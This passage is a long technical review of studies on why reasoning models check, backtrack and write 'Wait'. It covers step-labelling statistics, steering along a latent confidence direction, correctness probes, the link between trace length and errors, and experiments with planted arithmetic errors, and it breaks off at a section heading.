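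Given these error rates, model-made labels can support a claim that one kind of step is several times as common as another, but a difference of a few percentage points is weak evidence.

### Answers that stay the same

Looking only at the answers a trace proposes avoids much of the labelling problem. Two labellers may disagree about whether a paragraph is a check or a reversal, but they can more easily tell whether the answer has changed from 398 to 408. Cheng and colleagues counted the proposed answers, and how many of them were distinct, in about 9,400 traces from three 32-billion-parameter models. The questions came from three mathematics benchmarks and two multiple-choice sets.

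| Model | One distinct answer | Two | Three or more | Proposals per trace, one-answer traces | Proposals per trace, all traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 84.4% | 11.7% | 3.8% | 8.6 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 89.3% | 8.0% | 2.7% | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| Distill 32B | 87.6% | 9.3% | 3.1% | 4.7 | 5.7 |

(Distill 32B is a Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's traces.)

In a typical Olmo trace, the model reached an answer and returned to it seven or eight more times. The number of proposals varied widely between traces, partly because the traces came from both easy and hard benchmarks. For Olmo's one-answer traces, the standard deviation was 6.5 proposals, nearly as large as the mean.

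Traces in which the answer changed also had the most proposals. Olmo averaged 16.8 proposals when it gave two distinct answers and 26.6 when it gave three or more. Multiplying these averages by the shares in the table shows that the 11 to 16% of traces with a changed answer contained 22 to 29% of all proposals. Changes of answer are therefore concentrated in a minority of long traces.

A model can revise its reasoning without changing its answer. It may abandon one method, try a second and arrive at the same number, or it may find a slip in a line that did not affect the result. On multiple-choice questions, two different arguments can lead to the same letter. The count also leaves out corrections made before the model first proposes an answer. The table therefore puts a limit on one kind of revising, replacing a stated answer with a different one, but gives little information about changes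 of method.

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. According to the summary in *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), it found that verification after a candidate final answer rarely changes the final result. This finding applies most closely to bursts as defined here, because it concerns only what a model writes once it has an answer.

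### Rechecks that confirm

Long and colleagues looked at checking throughout the trace, not just after an answer. They collected traces from four models on four mathematics benchmarks, split them into steps at line breaks, and had GPT-5 label each step in up to three rounds. In the first round, a step counted as reflective only if it referred to the model's own reasoning in order to monitor, evaluate or revise it, so calculations did not count. Reflective steps often made up close to a third of all steps, and sometimes more.

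Every model had its highest share of reflective steps on MATH-500, which is easier than the AIME problems also in the test. This suggests that difficulty isn't what prompts models to reflect, since the share would then be expected to rise on harder problems. Harder problems may still produce more reflection in total, because their traces are longer.

In the second round, GPT-5 divided the reflective steps into rethinks and rechecks, this time using the surrounding text as context. A rethink revises an assumption, abandons a plan or introduces another approach. A recheck tests an intermediate result the model has already reached. For Qwen3-8B, rechecks were about 40 to 58% of reflective steps, depending on the benchmark, with larger shares on the easier ones. GPT-5 then judged whether each recheck had uncovered a mistake, and about 85 to 95% had not.

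These figures give an estimate of how much the dispute over failed checks matters in real traces. The effect is largest if, of every 100 reflective steps Qwen3-8B writes, 58 are rechecks and 42 are rethinks, and 15% of the rechecks find an error. Counting the failed rechecks as revising then changes the ratio of checking to revising from 58:42 to about 49:51. At the other end, with 40 rechecks of which 5% find an error, the ratio goes from 40:60 to 38:62. The invented passage exaggerated the problem because half of its checks failed. In Qwen3-8B's traces, the choice of label moves the ratio by at most about nine points, though that can be enough to make revising more common than checking.

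Checking makes up 40 to 58% of reflective steps. On the harder benchmarks, revising is at least as common as checking if rethinking counts as revising. That is a generous definition, because a model can consider another approach without retracting anything.

If most rechecks are redundant, a model should lose little by skipping them, and Long and colleagues tested this. They built a store of past rechecks by the same model, and GPT-5 labelled each one by whether it had corrected anything. While the model worked on a new problem, a small classifier detected the start of each recheck. The system then looked up similar past cases and took a vote of their labels. If the vote was that the recheck was unnecessary, the system inserted a short instruction to move on. It did not interrupt rethinks. This cut tokens by up to 20.3% with about the same accuracy, and on some datasets accuracy rose slightly.

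So much of the checking could have been skipped, at least on these problems. But a check that confirms a result can still be the right thing to do if the model could not have known in advance that the result was correct. The 85 to 95% figure measures only how checks turn out, so we can't infer from it whether doubt, habit or a false alarm triggered them.

### Corrections inside the working

Lee and colleagues had language models annotate 1,260 traces from five models, three of them reasoning models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and debating topics. About three-quarters of the checks were local, meaning that the model checked a step in the middle of its working rather than the final answer. Traces contained an average of 19.1 local checks and 6.1 checks of the final answer.

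In some of the local checks, the reasoning model explicitly corrected an earlier step. A language model judged 64% of the original steps and 84% of their replacements to be correct. The replacements also fed into a correct final answer more often, 20% of the time compared with 5% for the originals.

That is a real improvement, and it is the best evidence here that revising is useful. However, the judge rated 64% of the original steps correct, so an explicit correction is not proof of an earlier mistake. Some of those steps may have been valid inferences from a mistaken premise, since the judge was given only the earlier steps that each one drew on.

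The same holds for a model's remarks about its own steps. Across the three reasoning models, on mathematics and science, 78.1% of steps were correct when the model commented on them favourably, 66.2% when it expressed uncertainty and 45.6% when it commented unfavourably. The remarks are therefore informative, but almost half of the steps that the models criticised were correct.

These results are consistent with the finding that most checks confirm earlier work, because corrections can be rare and still be worth making. Long and colleagues found that a recheck seldom leads to a correction, while Lee and colleagues examined whether the corrections were improvements. The studies also cover different parts of the reasoning. Many local checks happen before the model has an answer it could stop at, so they fall outside a burst, whereas Cheng and colleagues count only what happens to answers the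 model has already written.

In Lee and colleagues' graphs of reasoning models' traces, 79.6% of the erroneous steps had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had dropped the line of reasoning that contained them. Another 6.0% fed into an answer that was correct anyway, and only 14.4% led to a wrong one. A model can thus also leave a mistake behind by dropping a line of reasoning, without ever writing that something was wrong. A scheme that requires an explicit statement of error, such as Li and colleagues' label for backtracking, will miss many of these cases.

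### Whether checking and revising dominate

Two studies label every step of a trace, so checking and revising can be compared directly with ordinary forward reasoning. Li and colleagues sampled 100 traces each from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on the same mathematics problems. All of the traces in their collection reached the right answer. Pardinas and colleagues labelled the AIME 2025 traces of a 15-billion-parameter model before and after they trained it with reinforcement learning. The model had already learned from reasoning traces before the reinforcement learning.

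| Traces from | Checking and backtracking | Forward steps | New ideas, subgoals and backward chaining | Non-productive steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (Li and colleagues) | 4.7% | 62.0% | 33.3% | No such label |
| gpt-oss-120b (Li and colleagues) | 2.9% | 74.6% | 22.5% | No such label |
| Apriel, before reinforcement learning (Pardinas and colleagues) | 10.9% | about 67% | about 0.5% | 21.4% |
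| Apriel, after reinforcement learning (Pardinas and colleagues) | 14.5% | about 69% | 2.4% | 14.2% |

(For Apriel, forward steps include setting up the problem and stating the final answer.)

Forward reasoning makes up between three-fifths and three-quarters of the steps in every set of traces, so checking and revising together make up at most two-fifths. The model judges' errors would have to be very large to reverse a gap of this size.

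Verification and backtracking were also about equally common in Apriel. Before reinforcement learning, 5.3% of steps were verification and 5.6% were backtracking. Afterwards, the figures were 8.1% and 6.4%. Verification became the more common of the two, but judges separate them too unreliably to draw a conclusion from a difference of less than two points.

Even if revising included every new idea in DeepSeek-R1's traces, checking and revising together would make up only 38% of steps, compared with 62% for deduction. For gpt-oss-120b, the total would be about 25%. Not every new idea is a change of course, either, because a model also has to propose its first approach. R1 does often follow one new idea with another, though. After a proposal, its next step was another proposal 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss-120b.

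Long and colleagues class roughly a third of steps as reflective, much more than the 3 to 15% in the table, but two differences in method explain most of the gap. First, their reflective steps include switches to a new strategy, which Li and colleagues would count as proposals. If a third of steps are reflective and 40 to 58% of those are rechecks, rechecks make up about 13 to 19% of all steps. Second, Long and colleagues gave their judge the surrounding text, so it could recognise a calculation as part of a check, while Li and colleagues gave theirs only one preceding step. Lee and colleagues' counts fall in between. They found 25 checks per trace, which is at most about 13% of steps, since their average trace had nearly 200.

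Counting tokens instead of steps could give a different share, because steps vary in length. In Apriel's correct responses, steps became about 35% shorter during reinforcement learning, while their number stayed about the same. A sentence such as "Let me check that" is short, but the recalculation it introduces may run to hundreds of tokens. Long and colleagues' experiment provides an indirect estimate, in which suppressing needless rechecks reduced total tokens by up to a fifth. That figure leaves out useful checks and all rethinking, so the full share must be higher in those traces, but it is also the largest reduction they obtained, not a typical one.

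Verification and backtracking do dominate the moves that depart from forward reasoning, if those moves are limited to the four behaviours that Gandhi and colleagues list. They made up about 96% of these behaviours in Apriel's traces before reinforcement learning and about 86% after it, while subgoal setting and backward chaining were rare. But this count leaves out non-productive steps, which don't move the solution forward either. With those included, verification and backtracking fall to about a third of the total before reinforcement learning and just under half after it. Before reinforcement learning, plain repetition was about twice as common as verification and backtracking combined.

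These shares all describe whole traces, including the first attempt at the problem, which is mostly forward reasoning. A burst excludes that attempt, so its share of checking is probably higher. It is hard to say how much higher, because a burst also contains some forward reasoning. The model repeats the arithmetic when it redoes a sum, and it must work through a new approach after abandoning an old one. It is clearer that the model usually returns to the answer it already had, often several times in one burst.

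## The view that low confidence sets off the burst

On this view, a model keeps working until its confidence in its current answer passes some threshold.

Such a rule would explain why so many checks change nothing. Suppose a model gives its first answer a 60% chance of being right and needs 90% before it stops. Suppose also that each check would expose a wrong answer half the time. After one check that finds no mistake, the chance rises to

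0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 75%

A second check that finds no error raises the model's confidence to 86% and a third raises it to 92%, so the model stops after three checks that all confirmed its answer. A model that began at 85% would need only one check. The calculation treats every check as independent evidence, but repeating the same multiplication in the same way should raise confidence by less.

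The rule also fits the higher perplexity that Zhu and colleagues measured before models resumed thinking. But a model could estimate its confidence well without using that estimate to decide when to stop, so the view needs evidence that models do both.

### A direction for confidence

The most direct test uses the latent confidence direction that Cheng and colleagues derived from their three models' own confidence ratings, which they split at the median. As a formula, the direction is

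v = (1/|M⁺|) Σ h(p) − (1/|M⁻|) Σ h(q)

where M⁺ is the set of high-rated proposals p, M⁻ the set of low-rated proposals q, and h the activations at one point in the network. If the activations were only two numbers long and averaged (3, 1) after high ratings and (1, 2) after low ones, the direction v would be (2, −1).

They took these activations from the end of the inserted rating sentence, where the model is about to give a number. The words that normally follow an answer therefore played no part in finding the direction, so any effect it has on the probability of "Wait" after an answer isn't built into the method.

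To steer a model, they replaced h with

h′ = h + α · n · v/‖v‖

where n is the average length of the activation vector at that point and ‖v‖ is the length of v. Setting α to 0.1 adds a vector a tenth as long as a typical activation. Setting it to 1 adds one as long as the activation itself, which is a very strong push.

The direction might reflect something that merely accompanies confidence, such as position, since ratings tend to rise as a trace goes on. Cheng and colleagues therefore built a second version of the direction from proposals matched for position. The matching removed 83% of the difference in position, and the new direction kept 89% of the original's effect on backtracking words. They also passed the direction through the model's output layer to see which words it favours. For Olmo 3, these included "flawless" and "perfected" at the high end and "questionable" and "uncertain"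 at the low end.

### An effect that runs one way

Cheng and colleagues then steered the models at the last token of an answer proposal and measured the probability that the next word would be a backtracking word such as "Wait". Subtracting the confidence direction raised this probability by 36 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model, and adding it lowered the probability by 22 to 34 points. Half of the proposals in the test set were final ones, where these words are already rare, so there was a limit to how far the average could fall.

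For comparison, they fitted a second direction for stopping by subtracting the average activations at mid-trace proposals from those at final ones. For each direction, the table gives the gap between the effects of subtracting it and adding it. The gap is in percentage points for the backtracking word and in points on the 0 to 9 scale for stated confidence.

| Model | Backtracking word: confidence direction | Backtracking word: stopping direction | Stated confidence: confidence direction | Stated confidence: stopping direction |
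|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 58.5 | 55.6 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 64.5 | 64.1 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| Distill 32B | 74.4 | 81.4 | 6.1 | 0.6 |

The confidence direction moves backtracking about as well as the direction fitted to stopping does, but the stopping direction barely moves stated confidence. A third direction, which separates proposals by the probability of a backtracking word, also has little effect on stated confidence, moving it by about a point or less.

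We would expect this asymmetry if confidence influences the choice of the next word but isn't influenced by it. Two other findings fit this one-way influence. First, the confidence direction affects backtracking most in the middle layers of the network, while the stopping direction remains effective through the last layers, where the model selects a word. Second, the stopping direction seems to relate mostly to particular words. In Olmo 3, it favours the start of the tag that closes the trace and disfavours "But", "However" and "Therefore".

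But this also suggests a less interesting reason for the asymmetry. A direction that mostly promotes a closing tag over "But" should have little effect on a rating, where the next token is a digit. The unchanged ratings show that it isn't a direction for confidence, but they don't settle whether deciding to stop can make a model more confident. The positive result is more informative, because there was no obvious reason for a direction taken from confidence ratings to affect "Wait" unless the two were connected.

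### Steering whole responses

A change in one word's probability doesn't necessarily change how long a model reasons, so Cheng and colleagues also had the models continue from answers proposed partway through their reasoning, while adding or subtracting the confidence direction at every new token. Adding it shortened the rest of the response by an average of 1,323 tokens and led to 4.2 fewer answer proposals. Subtracting it lengthened the rest by 2,511 tokens and led to 4.8 more proposals. At these steering strengths, overall accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points in every model.

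In one example, a grade-school problem describes a girl paying for lunch with quarters and twenty-dollar bills. Distill 32B had already worked out the correct total of $155, and without steering it stopped there. With the confidence direction subtracted, it gave the same answer, then reread the problem and wrote "Wait, hold on, let me think again". The question was easy and the answer correct, so artificially lowering the model's confidence was enough to start a burst in this case.

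The opposite happened with Olmo 3 on a competition problem. Without steering, the model gave the correct answer, 107, then wrote "But since this is an Olympiad problem, maybe the answer is smaller". With the steering direction added, it stopped after writing that its attempts had consistently led to 107.

Too much confidence may make a model less likely to correct a wrong answer. Cheng and colleagues took wrong proposals on questions that the same model had answered correctly in another attempt. Olmo 3 then reached the right answer in 16% of continuations without steering, 11% when they raised its confidence and 18% when they lowered it. The other two models showed smaller changes in the same directions. These differences come from about 60 proposals per model, so they are only suggestive, but they are what we would expect under this view if doubt sometimes leads a model to recheck its answer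 and correct it.

Steering from the first token tests the effect of a model's confidence before it has any answer. With α at 0.1, responses became 8 to 20% shorter. Average accuracy fell by 2.3 points in Olmo 3, 1.2 in Distill 32B and 0.4 in Qwen3, though only the drop in Olmo 3 was statistically significant. On the AIME 2026 problems, Olmo 3's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. Starting the steering only after 5,000 tokens removed most of the average accuracy loss, but also about half or more of the reduction in length. Cheng and colleagues suggest that early overconfidence makes a model skip backtracking at steps that the rest of the solution depends on.

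Steering shows that changing this direction can change behaviour, but not that a model left alone starts a burst because its activations have moved in the same way, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. Their steering was also strong. The figures for shorter responses come from pushes between a quarter and three-quarters as long as a typical activation, and somewhat stronger pushes can break a model. When they subtracted the direction from Qwen3 at half the typical length, its accuracy fell by 41 points and its mid-trace continuations grew by nearly 20,000 tokens. A model in that state is probably malfunctioning, so its extra length is weak evidence about the effects of ordinary doubt.

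### Confidence and stopping without steering

If a model normally stops when it is confident enough, its confidence should be higher at the proposal where it stops than at earlier ones. The ratings show this only weakly. Across about 67,000 proposals, the rank correlation between stated confidence and stopping was 0.15. Comparing each rating with the average for its own trace raised the correlation to 0.22. Because each trace has only one final proposal, the correlation could not have exceeded about 0.6 even if the relationship were perfect.

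For traces that ended in a wrong answer, the correlation was 0.01, or 0.13 within traces. This counts against the view if the ratings measure what controls stopping, because the rule should work the same way whether or not the model's confidence is justified.

The ratings may be a poor measure, though. A more direct measure is how far the activations at an answer proposal point along the confidence direction. The next table compares the two measures on Cheng and colleagues' test set. The highest possible correlation there is 0.87 because the set has many more final proposals.

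| Model | Stated confidence and stopping | Latent confidence and stopping | Latent confidence and probability of a backtracking word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.33 | 0.49 | −0.68 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.26 | 0.64 | −0.60 |
| Distill 32B | 0.22 | 0.00 | −0.46 |

In Olmo 3 and Qwen3, latent confidence tracks stopping much better than the model's own rating, even when the answer is wrong (0.36 and 0.58). These are the best figures for the view because they come from unsteered models.

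In Distill 32B, latent confidence predicts backtracking words but is unrelated to stopping. This is possible because the model follows about 38% of its mid-trace proposals with some other word, so it often continues without a "Wait". Cheng and colleagues point out that Olmo 3 and Qwen3 went through reinforcement learning, while Distill 32B only learned to imitate R1's traces. Reinforcement learning may therefore strengthen the link between confidence and stopping, but comparing three models that differ in many other ways can't establish that.

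Models also stop when they don't sound confident. Cheng and colleagues found traces that end in resignation, with the model remarking on how much time it has spent and settling for an answer. They conclude that high confidence may be enough to make a model stop, but not necessary. The stopping rule could still hold if the confidence threshold falls as a trace grows longer, as it would for a person running out of time. But a moving threshold makes the view harder to refute, unless someone measures the threshold independently.

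### What token entropy measures

In Cheng and colleagues' traces, the entropy of an answer sentence did not predict whether the model would stop. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*. They looked at traces from a 7-billion-parameter model. In passages dense with the most uncertain 5% of tokens, the most common words included "maybe", "perhaps", "wait" and "check". They infer that the model lacks the confidence to stop after it has reached a plausible conclusion.

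Cheng and colleagues measured uncertainty over the words of the answer, while Jiang and colleagues measured it at tokens where the model might change course. High entropy before "wait" may mean only that several continuations were plausible, even if uncertainty over the answer was low.

Cheng and colleagues found that when a model had just proposed an answer, the total probability of the backtracking words was usually either below 10% or above 90%. Whether the model will backtrack is therefore mostly settled by the time it finishes its answer sentence, so the signal to backtrack has to come from something other than uncertainty about the next word.

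Entropy is also a weak indicator of whether a solution has gone wrong. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) found that average entropy falls in much the same way over correct and incorrect solutions to grade-school problems. The two curves separate in places, and the shape of the whole curve helps predict whether the answer is right. But a model can write fluently and be confident about each next token throughout a wrong solution, so a test of the low-confidence view needs to measure confidence in the answer itself.

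### Signals of correctness inside the model

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, used probes to look for such a measure. They cut traces into passages wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait" or "double-check", and had another language model extract the answer in each passage and mark it right or wrong. They then trained a small classifier to predict that mark from the last-layer activations at the end of the passage.

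The researchers evaluated the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probes reached 0.80 to 0.84 on three mathematics benchmarks and 0.67 on logic puzzles. For a 32-billion-parameter model, they exceeded 0.9 on AIME problems. The probes' scores also worked well as probabilities. For most models and benchmarks, they differed from the actual share of right answers by 0.1 or less on average.

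The stopping rule needs a calibrated estimate of this kind, but part of the estimate may reflect how easy the question is more than whether the answer is right. Models get easy questions right more often, so a probe that detected only easiness would still do better than chance. Two results suggest this. The probe's accuracy peaked at 79%, but it was only 14 points lower a tenth of the way into a passage, well before the model reached the answer. And a probe trained on grade-school mathematics scored 0.56 on logic puzzles, barely better than chance, so it can't have learned a general signal of correctness.

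Zhang and colleagues then used a probe to stop the model early. When they ended each trace at the first answer the probe rated at least 90% likely to be right, the model used 19% fewer tokens and its accuracy stayed at 88.6%. With a threshold of 85%, it used 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy was 88.2%. Stopping after a fixed number of answers was less accurate, at about 82.5% compared with 87.4% for the probe at the same length.

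They conclude that reasoning models encode whether their answers are correct but don't make full use of that information. This result counts against the low-confidence view but doesn't rule it out. The model may be using the same signal with a much stricter threshold than 90%, or it may be using a different, noisier signal. It may also not use the signal at all. Early-stopping results can't distinguish these possibilities, because the experimenters decided when to stop.

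### A readable signal that doesn't help when steered

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, similarly object that the probe study never changed the signal to see what would happen. To run that test thoroughly, they trained a very small model, with 3 million parameters, on a task called ChainSearch. The model must combine some of six given numbers to reach a target, and it writes BACK whenever it abandons a step. In one training trace, the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target is 425. The trace contains 6 × 75 = 450, then BACK, and then the solution, 10 × 50 − 75.

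The task is useful because a program can check after every step whether the target can still be reached. Probes trained on the activations could predict whether the final answer would be correct, with above-chance accuracy early in a trace and an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end.

Nwadike and colleagues then steered the model along directions taken from the probes, directions taken from differences between averages, and a vector optimised directly to make correct answers more likely. None of them reliably helped. In one comparison on 256 problems, steering with the difference between averages corrected five answers and spoiled four, while the optimised vector corrected five and spoiled three. One version of probe steering corrected three and spoiled seven.

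These results don't contradict those of Cheng and colleagues, who changed how long models reasoned without making them much more accurate. Pushing a model towards "this is going well" gives it no new information about the problem, so there is little reason to expect better answers. If the low-confidence view is right, such a push should make the model go back less often. Steering did change how often the model wrote BACK, but the changes followed no common pattern across methods and places in the network.

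That counts against the view only a little, because the model learned when to go back by imitating a search program. The program, which produced the model's final training traces, made that choice using a formula that scored each branch. Nothing in this training required the model to use its own confidence.

### Trace length as a sign of uncertainty

If models reason for longer when they are uncertain, long traces should end in wrong answers more often than short ones. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, found this pattern. Length predicted errors about as well as the model's stated confidence, and the two carried partly different information. Longer traces were still linked to errors after the researchers adjusted for problem difficulty and for GRPO's tendency to lengthen wrong answers.

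*ShorterBetter* (2025) sampled ten responses to each of 150 mathematics problems and kept the problems that had both right and wrong responses. The wrong responses were about 5,500 tokens longer than the right ones for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and about 5,900 tokens longer for a 7-billion-parameter model. Because the right and wrong responses were to the same problems, differences in problem difficulty can't explain the gap.

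Length is less useful for judging a single trace. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong trace was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark, but the two groups' lengths overlapped heavily.

The relationship between length and accuracy also probably has little to do with self-checking. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) disputes Devic and colleagues' claim that training a model to reason fundamentally changes this relationship. In tests of eight models on MATH-500, length predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.872 in the reasoning models and 0.878 in the others. Gemma-3-27B, which has had no reasoning training, scored highest. The study's researchers had preregistered the opposite prediction, which makes the result more credible. When they fitted the relationship on one benchmark and applied it to another,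 AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.22 in every model.

Wrong answers can coincide with long responses even in models that have not learned to produce bursts. A wrong turn may lead to messier algebra that takes more lines to write. Trace length is consistent with the low-confidence view, but it can be measured only after the model stops, and many things besides doubt can increase it.

### Putting doubt into words

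Doubt that appears in a trace might influence later reasoning as well as reflect low confidence. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* that writing doubt down lets a model act on it later. If a model has an internal signal that a solution is going badly but writes only the next line of algebra, they argue, that signal has little influence on what follows. Once the model writes "I'm not sure" or "Is that step correct?", the remark can influence every later token.

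They put this in terms of entropy. Let Y be the right answer, s the text so far and Z the model's internal assessment of its progress. If Z carries information about Y that s does not, then

H(Y | s, Z) < H(Y | s)

so adding Z to the text reduces the uncertainty about the answer. They also derive a limit on how long this takes. Suppose that, at every step, the model has at least a probability p of writing a remark that reduces the uncertainty by at least δ. Then the expected number of steps until the uncertainty falls from H₀ to a target ε is at most

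(H₀ − ε) / (p · δ)

Suppose uncertainty starts at 3 bits and the target is 0.5 bits. If each step has a 10% chance of producing a useful remark, and each useful remark reduces uncertainty by 0.5 bits, the limit is 2.5 / 0.05 = 50 steps. This result assumes that useful remarks keep coming. It also assumes that written doubt is informative, which experiments would need to show.

The first inequality also needs care. The text and the model's fixed weights together determine Z, so Z would add nothing for an ideal reasoner who knew both. The benefit must be practical. A model does a limited amount of computation per token, and writing a conclusion down saves it from working the conclusion out again. Unwritten doubt can also affect later tokens, since they can draw on the activations at earlier ones through attention. Cheng and colleagues changed the next word by steering at a single token, before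 the model had written any doubt.

The researchers' other experiments do support the idea that written doubt matters. They replaced final proposals, after which the model would normally have stopped, with hedged versions such as "Perhaps the answer is X". This raised the probability of a backtracking word by 30 to 33 percentage points in all three models. In Qwen3, however, even a neutral replacement raised it by 9.5 points, so part of the effect came simply from altering the text.

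Adding a confident sentence was less effective at preventing a check than steering. When Cheng and colleagues added one after a mid-trace proposal, the probability of a backtracking word fell by 3 to 31 percentage points, compared with 48 to 71 points when they steered a single token at full strength. The added sentence made the models 16 to 44 points more likely to end their reasoning within the next 128 tokens, but a neutral "So the answer is X" produced two-fifths to two-thirds of that increase. Restating an answer seems to encourage a model to stop, whether or not the wording is confident.

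Kim, Luo and colleagues distinguish expressing doubt from acting on it. On their account, "Wait, is that correct?" supplies information, and the model may or may not then go back. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) offers some support for this distinction. On a set of visual puzzles, hedging words were denser in wrong traces than in right ones, even after the researchers controlled for length. Self-corrections were not detectably denser, though they should have been if low confidence led directly to revision. Wrong traces may still contain more corrections in total because they tend to be longer. On a second task, neither measure differed between wrong and right traces.

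## The view that the model has noticed a mistake

A burst might instead begin because the model has internally detected an error in a particular step. In the invented trace from the first section, the model writes that 17 × 4 is 58 and answers 398. On the error-detection view, its activations then contain a signal that 58 is wrong, and this signal makes "Wait" more likely.

This view would explain how a burst of self-checking targets a particular step, since the sign of a mistake is attached to that step. Low confidence alone does not explain this, because a 60% chance that the answer is right does not indicate which step to recheck.

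The view is compatible with the fact that many checks only confirm earlier work. A model sensitive enough to notice most of its mistakes will sometimes start checking after a correct step too. If correct steps greatly outnumber wrong ones, most checks can follow correct steps even when the model is good at detecting mistakes. But the view does require that, other things being equal, a check be more likely after a mistake than after a correct step.

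### Planting a mistake

Ordinary traces make that hard to test. Somebody has to find the mistakes first, and mistakes are most common on hard problems, where a model may check more for other reasons. Researchers therefore plant them. They stop a piece of correct working partway, change one number in a copy of it, and let the model continue from both versions:

> Clean: 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68.
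> Planted: 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 58.

Both versions have the same question, wording and length, so if "Wait" follows the second more often, the changed number must be the reason.

The method has one obvious weakness, which is that planted mistakes may stand out in a way that natural ones don't. The model did not write the planted 58 and would probably have given it a very low probability, while its own slips had a high enough probability for it to write them.

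### "Wait" as an alarm

Kou and colleagues, who trace the word itself mostly to training data, ran such a test on OLMo-3 7B at several points in its zero-RL training. For each problem they prepared a correct piece of working and a copy with one arithmetic error. They then recorded whether a revision marker appeared within the next two sentences. The hit rate HR is how often it did so after an error, and the false-alarm rate FA is how often it did so after correct working. Two measures from signal detection theory summarise the results:

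d′ = z(HR) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FA)]

Here z turns a probability into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The sensitivity d′ is 0 if the marker is equally common after errors and after correct steps, and it grows as the two rates separate. The criterion c is lower when the marker appears more readily overall.

| OLMo-3 7B | "Wait" after a planted error | "Wait" after correct working | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
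|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

In the second row, z(0.737) is about 0.63 and z(0.254) is about −0.66. Their difference gives the sensitivity. Their sum is close to zero, so the criterion is too.

This is the most direct support for the error-detection view, because changing one number made "wait" nearly three times as common. Before the experiment, Kou and colleagues had registered the opposite prediction, that the word would lose its link to errors as training went on. The link can also form without zero-RL. In the OLMo-3 models that learned from reasoning traces first, the sensitivity of revision markers as a group was already 0.82 (7B) and 0.97 (32B) before reinforcement learning, and it changed little afterwards.

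How much a "wait" reveals about a trace also depends on how common mistakes are. Suppose that one step in ten is wrong. After reinforcement learning, the chance that a given "wait" follows a real error is

(0.1 × 0.737) / (0.1 × 0.737 + 0.9 × 0.254) ≈ 24%

The same calculation with the earlier rates gives 21%. The gain is small because false alarms also became more common, and there are nine correct steps for every wrong one. Training made more difference to steps without a "wait", whose chance of being wrong fell from about 7% to about 4%.

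If only three steps in a hundred are wrong, the share of alarms that are correct drops from 24% to 8%, and the other 92% are false. That is within the range Long and colleagues reported for Qwen3-8B, where 85 to 95% of rechecks uncovered no mistake. They studied a different model and counted differently, but the calculation shows that an alarm for mistakes could produce mostly needless checks. It does not explain what causes the false alarms. "Wait" followed a quarter of the correct passages, so doubt or habit may cause much of the checking there.

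These percentages apply to a model's own mistakes only if it reacts to them as it does to planted ones. The test also interrupts the model partway through its work, so it measures what starts a check in general, not specifically what starts a burst after an answer.

### Mistakes that models correct in silence

A model can also correct a planted mistake without writing any check. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B and three models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's traces. GPT-5 wrote one arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, for each question in GSM8K and MATH-500. The researchers put this error at the start of the thinking section and let the model continue. They compared the conclusion of the thinking section with the final answer.

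In one case, the 32-billion-parameter model built on the false sum and ended its reasoning trace with $20, but then gave the correct answer, $18. The three DeepSeek models usually did this on GSM8K, giving the right answer after a wrong conclusion in the trace in 55 to 78% of cases. They corrected the error within the trace in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B did so more often, in 42.7% of GSM8K cases and 81.9% of MATH-500 cases. It gave the right answer after a wrong conclusion in 20.1% and 10.8% of cases, respectively.

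Phan and colleagues interpret the silent recoveries as a hidden ability to detect errors. They considered two other explanations. The model might have memorised the answers to well-known questions, but it also recovered on newly written ones. Or it might have ignored the trace and solved the problem again, but silent recoveries still occurred when the researchers hid the question from it. Another possibility remains, which is that the model may compute 3 + 4 afresh while writing out the answer and get 7 without detecting that the earlier 6 was wrong.

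If the hidden-detection account is right, the DeepSeek models detected most of the planted errors but rarely started a visible correction. Detecting a mistake would then not be enough to set off a burst, which is a problem for the error-detection view.

Silent recovery is also common in models without reasoning training. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted errors in the written working of Gemma-2-9B, an ordinary chat model. The model followed the error to a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, but in 40.9% on the harder BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the other GSM8K continuations reached the right answer without mentioning the error. The split between silent and explicit recovery is unreliable, because the silent share of recoveries ranged from 4 to 89% across four versions of the instructions to the model judge. Those instructions did not affect the share of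 cases that followed the error. That share was higher on the harder problems, which suggests that a model recovers from a planted mistake most easily when it could have solved the problem anyway.

### A direction for criticism

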